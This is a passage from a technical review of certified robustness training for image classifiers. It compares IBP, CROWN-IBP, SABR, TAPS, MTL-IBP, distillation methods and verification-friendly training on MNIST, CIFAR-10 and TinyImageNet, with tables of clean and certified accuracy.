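At each radius, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the IBP network is 18.2 points less accurate than the adversarially trained one. IBP-R recovers 15.2 of those points, and its certified accuracy is 10.7 points higher than IBP's. So at this radius, most of IBP's loss was not needed to reach its certified accuracy. The evidence is much weaker at 8/255, where IBP-R recovers only 9.2 of 27.1 points and its certified accuracy is 3.1 points lower than IBP's. Results from a smaller network trained at many radii are consistent with this. High tightness lowered even certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005, but raised it at radii of 0.01 and above. The two usual CIFAR-10 radii, 2/255 (about 0.008) and 8/255 (about 0.031), lie on either side of 0.01.

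Over-regularisation should also make a network fit its training images badly, which a shortage of data would not do. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured the share of training images that IBP could prove robust. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks can represent more functions and so should have raised it. Widening the layers, which reduces tightness less than adding layers does, raised the share steadily, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

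### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results, although it should help if loose bounds cause the loss. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) describe this paradox in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five bounding methods at a radius of 0.3. Their tightness score, which is different from τ, measures how many images each method can prove robust, over a range of radii, on one normally trained network.

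| Bounding method | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly, also known as CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The most informative comparison is between hBox and IBP. hBox uses intervals only for undecided ReLUs, meaning those that are on for some inputs in the set and off for others, and calculates everything else exactly. Any proof that succeeds with IBP therefore also succeeds with hBox, so the best possible network for hBox has at least the certified accuracy of the best possible network for IBP. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem for any two methods where one is strictly tighter than the other. Since training with hBox gave a worse network than training with IBP, gradient descent must have failed to find the networks that would have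 done at least as well.

They trace the failure to two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity. Suppose a network has one weight w and outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. For any w from −1 to 1, the true minimum output is 1, and IBP computes it exactly. DeepPoly bounds the ReLU from below by either zero or the line x + w, choosing whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper bounds. For w up to 0, it chooses zero and correctly computes a minimum of 1. Just above 0, it switches to x + w, and the computed minimum drops to w, which is almost 0. The gradient there reflects only the slow rise of this minimum with w, not the jump to 1 on the other side of the switch.

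The second property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. If gradient descent shifts the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and DeepPoly use lines whose slopes are ratios of earlier bounds, and these ratios multiply from layer to layer. Their bounds are therefore ratios of polynomials in δ, whose degree can reach 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

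Every method in the table except IBP has at least one of these defects. hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP have both defects. Across four image sets and several networks, a tighter method beat IBP only once, when CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% against IBP's 40.4% on one set of clothing images. Jovanović and colleagues tried to remove the defects by changing how the methods bound each ReLU, but fixing one property often made another worse, and none of the modified methods beat IBP.

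That evidence is mostly correlational, since the five methods differ in many ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of discontinuity. They loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU, then made versions that widened the intervals by less but in jumps, which made them strictly tighter but discontinuous. At one setting, the continuous version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. A version with few jumps reached 78.3%, so its tightness outweighed the discontinuity. Versions with more jumps fell to 68.0%, then 24.9%, and finally 11.3%, about what a network gets by labelling every image as a one.

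### Gaussian loss smoothing

If the shape of the loss is the obstacle, smoothing the loss should let the tighter bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this prediction. They replace the loss at weights θ by its average over random weights near θ:

smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + noise),

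where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In the example with one weight, averaging turns the jump at w = 0 into a slope, and its gradient points towards the better side. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and has gradients everywhere, under mild conditions, and that smoothing makes local optima less sharp. The choice of σ matters, because too little smoothing leaves the bad optima in place and too much flattens the good ones as well.

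Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network. One of the two approximations, PGPE, samples random changes to the weights in opposite pairs, compares the losses within each pair and moves the weights towards the change with the lower loss. The table gives clean and certified accuracy for a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The same complete verifier checked every network, so a difference in certified accuracy does not merely reflect which bound the training used.

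| Bounding method in training | Ordinary gradients: clean, certified | Smoothed loss (PGPE): clean, certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 48.05%, 37.69% | 44.55%, 34.09% |
| CROWN-IBP | 44.49%, 35.75% | 51.19%, 37.51% |
| DeepPoly | 47.70%, 36.72% | 54.17%, 38.95% |

IBP has the highest clean and certified accuracy when trained with ordinary gradients, but the lowest when trained with smoothing. DeepPoly with smoothing beats IBP with ordinary gradients by 6.12 points of clean accuracy and 1.26 points of certified accuracy. This second comparison is less controlled because the smoothing runs, which used PGPE, started from an adversarially trained network and the runs with ordinary gradients did not.

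At a radius of 8/255, smoothing did not close the gap. DeepPoly with PGPE reached 31.37% clean and 22.19% certified accuracy, compared with 34.63% and 25.72% for ordinary IBP training. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need the stronger regularisation that IBP provides.

PGPE is too slow for larger networks, so Balauca and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights. This is up to 40 times faster but lacks PGPE's theoretical backing, because the averaged gradients don't reflect jumps in the loss. On a five-layer network at 2/255, it still raised DeepPoly's clean accuracy from 65.43% to 67.88% and its certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%, ahead of the best IBP-based method on the same network. Training the usual seven-layer network this way still takes too much computation. They also caution that discontinuity, roughness and sensitivity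 may not be the only causes of the paradox.

### Losses that mix proofs and attacks

The methods in common use keep IBP, because its loss is easy to minimise, and reduce its influence on the network. Each has a setting that moves the result between clean accuracy and provability. In the original IBP training of Gowal and colleagues, this is the weight κ on the clean loss:

loss = κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_IBP.

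They moved gradually to equal weights on the two loss terms by lowering κ from 1 to ½, while raising the radius from zero. Without this gradual start, the first training steps would minimise a bound so loose that shrinking the network's weights would be the quickest way to reduce it.

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues (2019) presented in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, adds a second setting β. The method uses IBP for the limits inside the network and the tighter CROWN only for the final scores, which keeps the computation cheap. It then mixes the resulting limits with those from IBP alone:

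limit = β·(CROWN-IBP limit) + (1 − β)·(IBP limit).

Training usually starts with β = 1, when the IBP bounds are loosest, and ends with β = 0, after IBP training has tightened them. A mixture of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so changing β never invalidates the result. As the paradox would suggest, Jovanović and colleagues found that keeping β at 1 throughout training was worse than plain IBP, but lowering it to 0 was often better.

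*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) presents SABR, which keeps the bounding method the same but applies it to a smaller region during training. SABR first uses an attack to look for a point in the perturbation set with a high loss. It then places a small box of radius λε around that point, moving the centre towards x just far enough for the box to fit inside the set, and computes the IBP loss over the box. SABR is equivalent to IBP training when λ = 1, because the box is then the whole perturbation set, and to adversarial training when λ = 0, because the box is then a single point. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even a box with λ = 0.4 fills only 0.4³⁰⁷² of the perturbation set's volume.

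Mao and colleagues also used SABR to vary how strongly training pushed towards tight bounds while keeping the radius fixed. They trained seven-layer networks for a radius of 2/255 and lowered λ from 1. Clean and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached 0.4, where tightness τ fell below 0.5. In another experiment, tightness depended mainly on λε, the size of the box propagated through IBP, and much less on the target radius ε. Both results support the view that full IBP training tightens bounds more than a good verifier needs.

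*TAPS* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the network into a feature extractor, made of the earlier layers, and a classifier, made of the rest. IBP computes a box that contains every output of the feature extractor, and an attack then searches this box for the point where the classifier's loss is highest. The resulting estimate of the worst-case loss has two errors that partly offset each other. The box contains points that no input can produce, which makes the estimate too high, and the attack may miss the worst point, which makes it too low.

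TAPS is tuned by choosing the layer at which the network is split. Using IBP for more layers brings the method closer to pure IBP, and using it for fewer brings it closer to adversarial training. The error of IBP grows exponentially with depth, so stopping it early avoids much of the looseness. The point found by the attack depends on the limits of the box in a way that has no proper gradient, so TAPS supplies an artificial one to let training adjust both halves of the network together. A variant, STAPS, begins with SABR's small box instead of the whole perturbation set.

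MTL-IBP simply averages the two losses:

loss = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP.

It comes from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. They call a loss expressive if one parameter moves it continuously, and always upwards, from the attack loss to the IBP loss. SABR qualifies, and so does their CC-IBP, which averages the score differences before computing the loss:

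loss = L applied to (1 − α)·(differences at the attacked input) + α·(IBP limits on the differences).

On CIFAR-10, the best α for MTL-IBP was between 0.001 and 0.01 at radius 2/255 and about 0.5 at 8/255. Even a small α can give the IBP term a large share of the total loss, because IBP losses can be very large. If L_attack is 0.4 and L_IBP is 15, an α of 0.02 gives a total of 0.392 + 0.3, so the IBP term makes up almost half.

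SABR and TAPS were designed to train on a loss close to the true worst case. If inaccurate bounds were the whole problem, the closest estimate should give the best network. De Palma and colleagues tested this on held-out images, estimating the worst-case loss with a complete verifier limited to 15 seconds per score difference. The networks with the best balance of clean and verified loss came from training losses above the verifier's estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Overestimating the worst-case loss can evidently improve that balance, perhaps because a verifier with limited time also needs reasonably tight bounds.

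### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, and two recent methods use them as teachers for distillation, in which a student network learns both to predict the labels and to imitate a teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-DIST, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher and learns to imitate the teacher's features, which are the inputs to its last layer.

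Let t be the teacher's value for one feature of the unchanged image. The student's value should stay near t for every input in the perturbation set, so the ideal penalty is the largest squared distance between the two over that set. CC-DIST approximates this penalty much as CC-IBP approximates the worst-case loss. It moves the student's value at the attacked input a fraction α of the way towards each of the two IBP limits, takes the larger squared distance from t and adds these up over all features. Suppose t = 1, the student's value at the attacked input is 0.8, and its IBP limits are 0 and 3. With α = 0.1, the two mixed values are 0.72 and 1.02, and this feature adds 0.28² ≈ 0.078 to the penalty. It would add 0.04 with α = 0 and 4 with α = 1. Training minimises the CC-IBP loss plus a multiple of the penalty.

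AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues used for the CIFAR-10 network with 79.21% clean accuracy, keeps the teacher away from the bounds. It starts from MTL-IBP and replaces the attack loss:

loss = (1 − α)·KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x′) + α·L_IBP.

Here x′ is the attacked input and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they agree. The student therefore learns to give the same answer on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the score differences grow, and it approaches zero only as they go to infinity. A teacher that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1 sets a finite target of ln 8, or about 2.1, for the difference between their scores. A finite target may suit IBP, because larger score differences usually need larger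 weights, and larger weights widen the intervals.

The student has to imitate its teacher on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. Melis and colleagues trained students without any IBP term at radius 2/255. One that copied its teacher only on clean images reached 89.89% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack was 41.69 points below the teacher's. A student trained on the KL term above matched the teacher's accuracy on both clean and attacked images. De Palma likewise found that CC-DIST works only if the teacher is robust to attacks.

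When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST and AD-CERT with the same teacher and verifier, CC-DIST still had higher clean accuracy and AD-CERT still had higher certified accuracy. They acknowledge that more tuning of CC-DIST might narrow the difference in certified accuracy.

### Where the guarantee comes from

The mixed losses do not guarantee an upper bound on the worst-case loss, for different reasons. In SABR, the worst input may lie outside the small box. In TAPS, the attack on the classifier may miss the worst input. For MTL-IBP, suppose the attack loss is 0.4, the true worst-case loss is 0.6 and the IBP loss is 15. The mixed loss is then 0.546 with α = 0.01, which is below the worst case, and 0.692 with α = 0.02, which is above it. In practice, nobody can tell whether the mixed loss is too low without knowing the true worst case. AD-CERT does not guarantee the lower bound either. If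 a student is almost certain of the correct class everywhere in the perturbation set, its worst-case loss is almost zero, but its KL term is large whenever the teacher is less certain.

None of this weakens the final proof, because the verifier checks only the finished network, over the full perturbation set, and its proof is valid however the weights were chosen. Training could not have provided the guarantee, because even a pure IBP loss bounds the error only on the training images, and users want proofs for new images.

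A badly chosen training loss leads to failed proofs and long running times. IBP-trained networks have such tight bounds that fast incomplete verifiers can prove most of their true properties. Networks trained with mixed losses often need branch and bound, and need it more as α falls, so part of the accuracy these losses recover comes with longer verification times. On a set of small ImageNet photographs, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05, because the method takes so much computation. They suspect that smaller values would have given better results.

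### Whether the trade-off itself has moved

If one network is better than another on both accuracies, with the same architecture, radius and verifier, that is evidence that these settings do more than move a network along one fixed trade-off. The evidence is stronger if one method's whole Pareto front lies beyond another's after equal tuning, because poor settings for the older method are then a less likely cause.

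Mixed losses can produce higher clean and certified accuracy than pure IBP. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP and IBP on the same seven-layer network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP had 11.33 points more clean accuracy and 8.42 points more certified accuracy. The published CC-DIST network beats the same IBP network by 14.06 points of clean accuracy and 8.61 points of certified accuracy. Its gain in clean accuracy is two thirds of the gap between IBP and adversarial training on this architecture. Melis and colleagues found that lowering α in AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, which moves the loss away from pure IBP, at first raised both accuracies. Certified accuracy collapsed only when α became very small, so the trade-off between the two begins well away from pure IBP.

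The objection is stronger when applied to the mixed losses themselves. De Palma and colleagues improved on published TinyImageNet results by at least 8.58 points of clean accuracy and 3.93 points of certified accuracy, but SABR performed about as well as their new losses when they tuned it carefully too. Kaulen and colleagues compared methods across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy and found that recent progress was smaller than published results suggest, especially at larger radii. In CTBENCH, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP has 5.77 points more clean accuracy than pure IBP but only 0.13 points more certified accuracy.

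## The view that networks can be made easier to verify at little cost

A neural network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many settings of the weights give about the same accuracy. Lin, Ivanov and colleagues argue in *T4V* that training should pick a setting that is also easy to verify. For example, the small network 1 − ReLU(−x) matched the outputs of a network with loose IBP bounds but is easier to verify. If most of the accurate networks have an equivalent with tight bounds, training for verifiability need not reduce accuracy much.

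Researchers who take this view often measure verifiability by the time a verifier needs, or by the share of queries it settles within a time limit. A query asks, for example, whether any change within radius ε can alter the label a network gives an image. Either a proof or a counterexample settles it, so a network can be quick to verify because it is not robust. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. At radius 0.3, the verifier averaged 10.4 seconds per query on one adversarially trained network, less than on three comparable networks, but it proved no image robust. Attacks found counterexamples for most queries, and the rest timed out at 120 seconds.

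### Keeping ReLUs on or off

Complete verifiers spend most of their time on undecided ReLUs, which *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) calls unstable. A stable ReLU stays on or stays off over the whole perturbation set, so the verifier doesn't have to split it into two cases.

To make more ReLUs stable, Xiao and colleagues compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input of each ReLU and add a penalty to the training loss:

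RS loss = −tanh(1 + u·l), summed over all ReLUs.

The product u·l is negative when the limits lie on opposite sides of zero. Limits of −2 and 2 give a penalty of 0.995, while limits of 0.5 and 1.5 give −0.941. The limits come from interval arithmetic, which can classify a stable ReLU as unstable but never the reverse. Training therefore also penalises some ReLUs that are already stable, a form of the over-regularisation described for IBP.

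Xiao and colleagues first tried simpler changes to an adversarially trained network. They penalised the absolute size of the weights, set very small weights to zero, and replaced ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off with linear functions. The table shows how adding each step in turn affected the results on MNIST at radius 0.1.

| Step added | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable ReLUs per image | Average solving time |
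| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on weight size | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| Small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| Rarely switching ReLUs replaced | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| RS loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour per image, while the other rows cover the whole test set with a limit of 120 seconds per image. All the steps together lowered clean accuracy by 0.49 points. The penalty on weight size lowered it by 0.17 points and produced most of the speedup. In a separate comparison, a heavier RS loss made verification 65 times faster than no RS loss but lowered accuracy by 1.00 point.

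The last step, adding the RS loss, hardly changed the network's robustness. Before it, the verifier proved 91.58% of images robust and left another 2.87% undecided, so at most 94.45% could be robust. Afterwards, only 0.05% were undecided, and the maximum was 94.38%. The RS loss raised the share of images proved robust because the verifier could finish more proofs in time.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the RS loss raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The network may also have become less robust, because accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on the true share of robust images, fell from 31.28% to 22.74%. Much of the ten-point loss in clean accuracy was avoidable, since a version trained with looser interval bounds lost only 4.50 points and still had 18.90% of images proved robust. At radius 2/255, the RS loss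 lowered clean accuracy by 3.52 points and shortened the average solving time from 21.8 to 13.5 seconds, but it raised the share of images proved robust by only 0.40 points.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST classifier. If every ReLU is stable over a perturbation set, the network is linear on that set. Keeping every ReLU stable over a larger radius makes the network linear over a larger region around each image, which leaves it less freedom to fit the data.

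Unstable ReLUs are still a common target of this research. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) treats the number of neurons a verifier may have to split as an important measure of difficulty. In *Training for Verification* (2024), Xu, Mozumder and colleagues stabilise neurons with methods that include shifting their biases during training. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* introduces a penalty for each unstable neuron equal to the smaller of |l| and u, which is how far the nearer limit must move to make the neuron stable. This penalty could work better than the RS loss on very unstable neurons. When the limits change from −2 and 2 to −2 and 1.5, the penalty falls from 2 to 1.5, while the RS loss falls only from 0.995 to 0.964 and so provides only a weak training signal.

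### Weights of the same sign

Lin and colleagues propose a general loss for training networks that are easier to verify:

loss = αL_o + (1 − α)L_v.

L_o is the loss for the original task, and L_v is low when the network has a property that suits the chosen verifier. Lowering α from 1 puts more emphasis on that property. For verifiers based on interval bounds, they chose the property that all weights in a layer have the same sign. They prove that interval arithmetic is then exact for a network without activation functions, because no terms cancel.

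In the example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −0.01 and 0.01. Two hidden neurons compute a = x₁ + x₂ and b = 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the output is 5a − 3b. This equals −4(x₁ + x₂), so its true range is −0.08 to 0.08, but interval arithmetic gives −0.28 to 0.28. Changing the weight −3 to 3 makes the output 14(x₁ + x₂), whose true range is −0.28 to 0.28. The interval is now exact, but no narrower. Giving both output weights the same sign removes the looseness here only by changing the function, and a narrower interval also requires smaller weights.

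The penalty of Lin and colleagues encourages both:

L_v = 0.9·(size of the negative weights) + 0.1·(size of the positive weights), summed over all layers,

where size means the square root of the sum of squares. They did not forbid negative weights altogether, since this could restrict the network too much. A ReLU network with no negative weights can never lower any score when a pixel gets brighter. Some looseness would remain even then, because a robustness proof subtracts one score from another.

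Lin and colleagues tested the penalty on three MNIST networks, using 200 randomly chosen test images and a limit of 60 seconds per image. They measured verifiability as the share of images for which the verifier finished in time. As α fell, verifiability rose to as much as 90% for the networks with two hidden layers. Values of α very close to 1 already gave large gains for a small loss of accuracy. When α fell past what they call an inflection point, the losses of accuracy and robustness became prohibitive. They plot this trade-off as curves and do not give exact accuracies.

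The network with five hidden layers lost more accuracy. When L_o already included an IBP loss, only a narrow range of α worked for this network, and below that range the results varied greatly with the random starting weights. A small CIFAR-10 network, which reached 73.38% clean accuracy without the penalty, also became easier to verify but lost some accuracy, and its results again varied more between runs. Lin and colleagues leave open whether verifiability conflicts with accuracy or training merely fails to find weights that provide both.

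### Editing a trained network

Many networks fit the same data, so it may be possible to replace a trained network with one that gives the same answers and is easier to verify. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, do this one layer at a time. For each layer, they solve a linear program that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases, which sets many of them to zero. On a set of validation images, every ReLU must stay on or off as before, and the network must keep giving the correct label. Each output of the edited layer must also stay within a tolerance t of its old value, so t = 0.1 allows a change of at most 10%.

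Even with t = 0, a layer can have considerable freedom. Each neuron in the first layer of the MNIST networks has 784 weights and a bias, but the constraint fixes its value on at most 200 validation images, so many choices of weights give exactly the same values on those images. The constraint doesn't guarantee anything about the network's behavior on other images.

With t = 0, editing a network with two layers of 50 neurons raised the share of test images that DeepPoly could prove robust from 22.5% to 75.5% at radius 0.03. For a network with eight layers of 200 neurons, the share rose from 22.5% to 80% at radius 0.01, but only from zero to 3% at 0.03. Baninajjar and colleagues report up to 76 times as many verified images, a figure that comes from a network where the number rose from one to 76 out of 200.

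They also ran a complete verifier on the smallest network to check whether each of 200 images could be mistaken for each of the nine wrong digits, a total of 1,800 queries. With a limit of ten minutes per image, editing reduced the undecided queries from 954 to 288. In 269 queries, the verifier found that the original network was not robust and proved that the edited one was, so part of the gain was an increase in actual robustness.

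Clean accuracy on MNIST stayed in about the same range. But the test used only 200 images, so a change of 0.26 points, the size of the drop that the RS loss caused on MNIST, would be about half an image. Baninajjar and colleagues also edited networks that detect medical problems, training one for each patient. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for epileptic seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for irregular heartbeats.

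A larger tolerance lets the linear program set more weights to zero but can lower accuracy. For an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, clean accuracy was above 90% at t = 0 and t = 0.1 but fell to 80% at t = 0.3. Baninajjar and colleagues attribute the fall to too few validation images for a network of this size, and found that using more images improved accuracy.

### Consistent neurons without computed bounds

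Liu and colleagues also try to keep ReLUs from switching, but they don't compute limits during training. For each training image x, they use an attack to search the perturbation set for the image x′ on which the neurons behave most differently, and they penalise the difference. They measure how closely the inputs to each layer's ReLUs at x and x′ point in the same direction, because counting the ReLUs that switched would give no useful gradient. They also penalise differences between the network's final outputs at x and x′, and they give less weight to layers with many neurons so that these layers can still learn complex features.

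A ReLU can behave the same way at x and x′ but switch at some other point in the perturbation set. This method can therefore miss unstable ReLUs, whereas the interval limits in the RS loss can only overcount them.

The table compares networks that Liu and colleagues trained at radius 0.3, or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and then verified at a smaller radius. They compared their method with two kinds of adversarial training and the RS loss.

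| Network | Radius verified | Clean accuracy: consistency, rivals | Proved robust: consistency, best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, large | 0.2 | 99.0%, 99.1–99.3% | 46.3%, 2.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | 0.2 | 81.6%, 86.2–89.3% | 42.4%, 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 4/255 | 51.8%, 56.0–62.8% | 31.0%, 30.0% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 4/255 | 54.9%, 60.9–69.5% | 28.0%, 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 4/255 | 64.9%, 69.5–75.5% | 2.5%, 1.0% |

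Consistency training reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 points on the large MNIST network, but on all three CIFAR-10 networks its clean accuracy was 4.2 to 14.6 points lower than that of every rival method. At radius 2/255, it also led to fewer proofs than any rival method on the small and medium CIFAR-10 networks. Even on MNIST, the verifier proved nothing about the large network at the full training radius of 0.3, although more than half of the network's neurons were stable.

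Combining consistency training with the RS loss gave a similar contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the large MNIST network, it raised the share of proofs at radius 0.2 by 87.0 points compared with the RS loss alone and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points. On the large CIFAR-10 network, it raised the share of proofs at radius 2/255 by 32.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 13.4 points.

Because these accuracies differ so much, Liu and colleagues also compared networks with similar clean accuracy. They started from a normally trained small CIFAR-10 network and adjusted it with each method for radius 2/255.

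| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 77.6% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| RS loss | 75.0% | 26.4% | 1.5% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 56.1% | 33.0% |
| RS loss | 69.3% | 56.7% | 44.5% |
| Consistency | 69.0% | 56.4% | 46.0% |

This is good evidence that networks can gain some verifiability with little loss of accuracy. Giving up 2.6 points of clean accuracy raised the share of images proved robust from 0.5% to 33.0%, while giving up another 6.0 points added only 13.0 points. At 75% accuracy, consistency training produced 22 times as many proofs as the RS loss, but at 69% the two methods differed by only three images out of 200. Much of the first gain came with greater resistance to attacks, so easier verification does not explain all of it.

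### A better method or an easier demand

The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that the task and the radius strongly affect how much accuracy is lost. Adding the RS loss lowered accuracy by 0.26 to 0.42 points on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 by 3.52 points at a radius of 2/255 and 10.24 points at 8/255. The method and the basic network design were the same, although the weight on the RS loss varied.

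Certified training can reduce accuracy only slightly on MNIST too. At radius 0.1, a certified network that Xiao and colleagues took from earlier work had 98.92% clean and 96.33% certified accuracy, while their own small network, trained with the RS loss, had 98.68% and 94.33%. At radius 0.3, the same certified method did much worse than the RS loss, with 85.13% clean and 56.90% certified accuracy against 97.33% and 80.68%. Another certified method reached 96.60% and 82.00% at that radius, measured on 500 images. Methods that aim for faster verification therefore have no consistent advantage over certified training on this data set.

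The experiments also use small networks, and the comparisons do not measure how much accuracy is lost by that choice. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network in the matched comparison reached 77.6% accuracy, while the seven-layer network in CTBENCH reached 91.27%. Making the network larger can undo the gain in verifiability. With the RS loss on MNIST at radius 0.3, Xiao and colleagues proved 80.68% of images robust for their small network but only 59.60% of the first 1,000 images for a larger one, which had slightly higher clean accuracy.

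Small radii also make verification easier. Lin and colleagues chose each radius so that verification would be neither trivial nor hopeless. On MNIST, where the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3, they used 20/255 (about 0.08) for their smallest network and 8/255 (about 0.03) for the one with five hidden layers. At 8/255, the larger of the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the small consistency-trained network of Liu and colleagues had 51.8% clean accuracy and was proved robust on 7.5% of images. COLT, a certified training method in the earlier comparison by Mao and colleagues, had almost the same clean accuracy, 51.7%, but 26.7% certified accuracy. The networks and verifiers differ, but the gap suggests that consistency training does not replace certified training at large radii.

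A recent preprint also supports this view. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) found that IBP training gave 78% certified accuracy on MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training led to 94% certification at small perturbations. That 94% is higher than the clean accuracy of every robustly trained CIFAR-10 network described so far, so it may be a share of selected or correctly classified images. The result still suggests that a network may need no special training for verification when the radius is small enough.

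A better verifier could also exploit stability without changing the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that stability training produces a proof about a modified network instead of the original. As its verifier splits the problem into cases, it looks for neurons that become stable within part of the perturbation set. The network's weights do not change, so its clean accuracy stays the same.

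## How much accuracy image classifiers lose

Most research on certified training uses the same five benchmarks: MNIST at radii 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, at 1/255. The table gives results for CNN7, the usual seven-layer network. Melis and colleagues trained the AD-CERT networks, and the other columns come from CTBENCH, in which Mao and colleagues tuned and compared older methods. Each pair lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

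| Benchmark | Normal training (clean only) | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP | AD-CERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.87%, 98.26% | 99.08%, 98.40% | 99.18%, 98.37% | 99.25%, 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.54%, 93.80% | 98.66%, 93.68% | 98.74%, 93.90% | 98.85%, 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 67.49%, 55.99% | 77.86%, 63.61% | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.21%, 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 52.71%, 35.34% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 53.69%, 35.84% |
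| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 26.77%, 19.82% | 30.58%, 20.96% | 35.97%, 27.73% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP loses 23.78 points of clean accuracy compared with normal training. AD-CERT loses 12.06 points and has 9.09 points more certified accuracy than IBP, so about half of IBP's loss was unnecessary for the certified accuracy it achieved.

Melis and colleagues used a different verifier from CTBENCH, but this difference cannot explain the gain in certified accuracy. The IBP network's accuracy under attack is 56.10%, so even a perfect verifier could have raised its certified accuracy by at most 0.11 points.

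The pattern is similar on TinyImageNet, where AD-CERT recovers 13.29 of the 21.19 points that IBP loses and raises certified accuracy by 8.37 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it recovers only 5.18 of 42.76 points and raises certified accuracy by 0.56 points, from 35.28% to 35.84%.

### Radius and data set

AD-CERT loses 12.06 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 and 37.58 points at 8/255. On MNIST, the loss is only 0.65 points at a radius of 0.3, almost ten times as large as 8/255. The data set therefore matters at least as much as the radius. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a shift of 0.3 rarely makes a dark pixel look bright, whereas photographs contain many shades in between. Mao and colleagues instead attribute the small loss on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 to the network having enough capacity for the task.

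AD-CERT loses 7.90 points of accuracy on TinyImageNet and 12.06 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As a share of the normally trained network's correct answers, the loss is larger on TinyImageNet (16%) than on CIFAR-10 (13%), because that network classifies fewer than half of the TinyImageNet images correctly. The TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 results differ in images, number of classes and radius, so the table cannot show which of these causes the difference in loss.

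The datasets rank differently again when compared by error rate. AD-CERT multiplies the error rate by 5.3 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by 2.3 on MNIST at 0.3, where accuracy falls by just 0.65 points, and by only about 1.15 on TinyImageNet.

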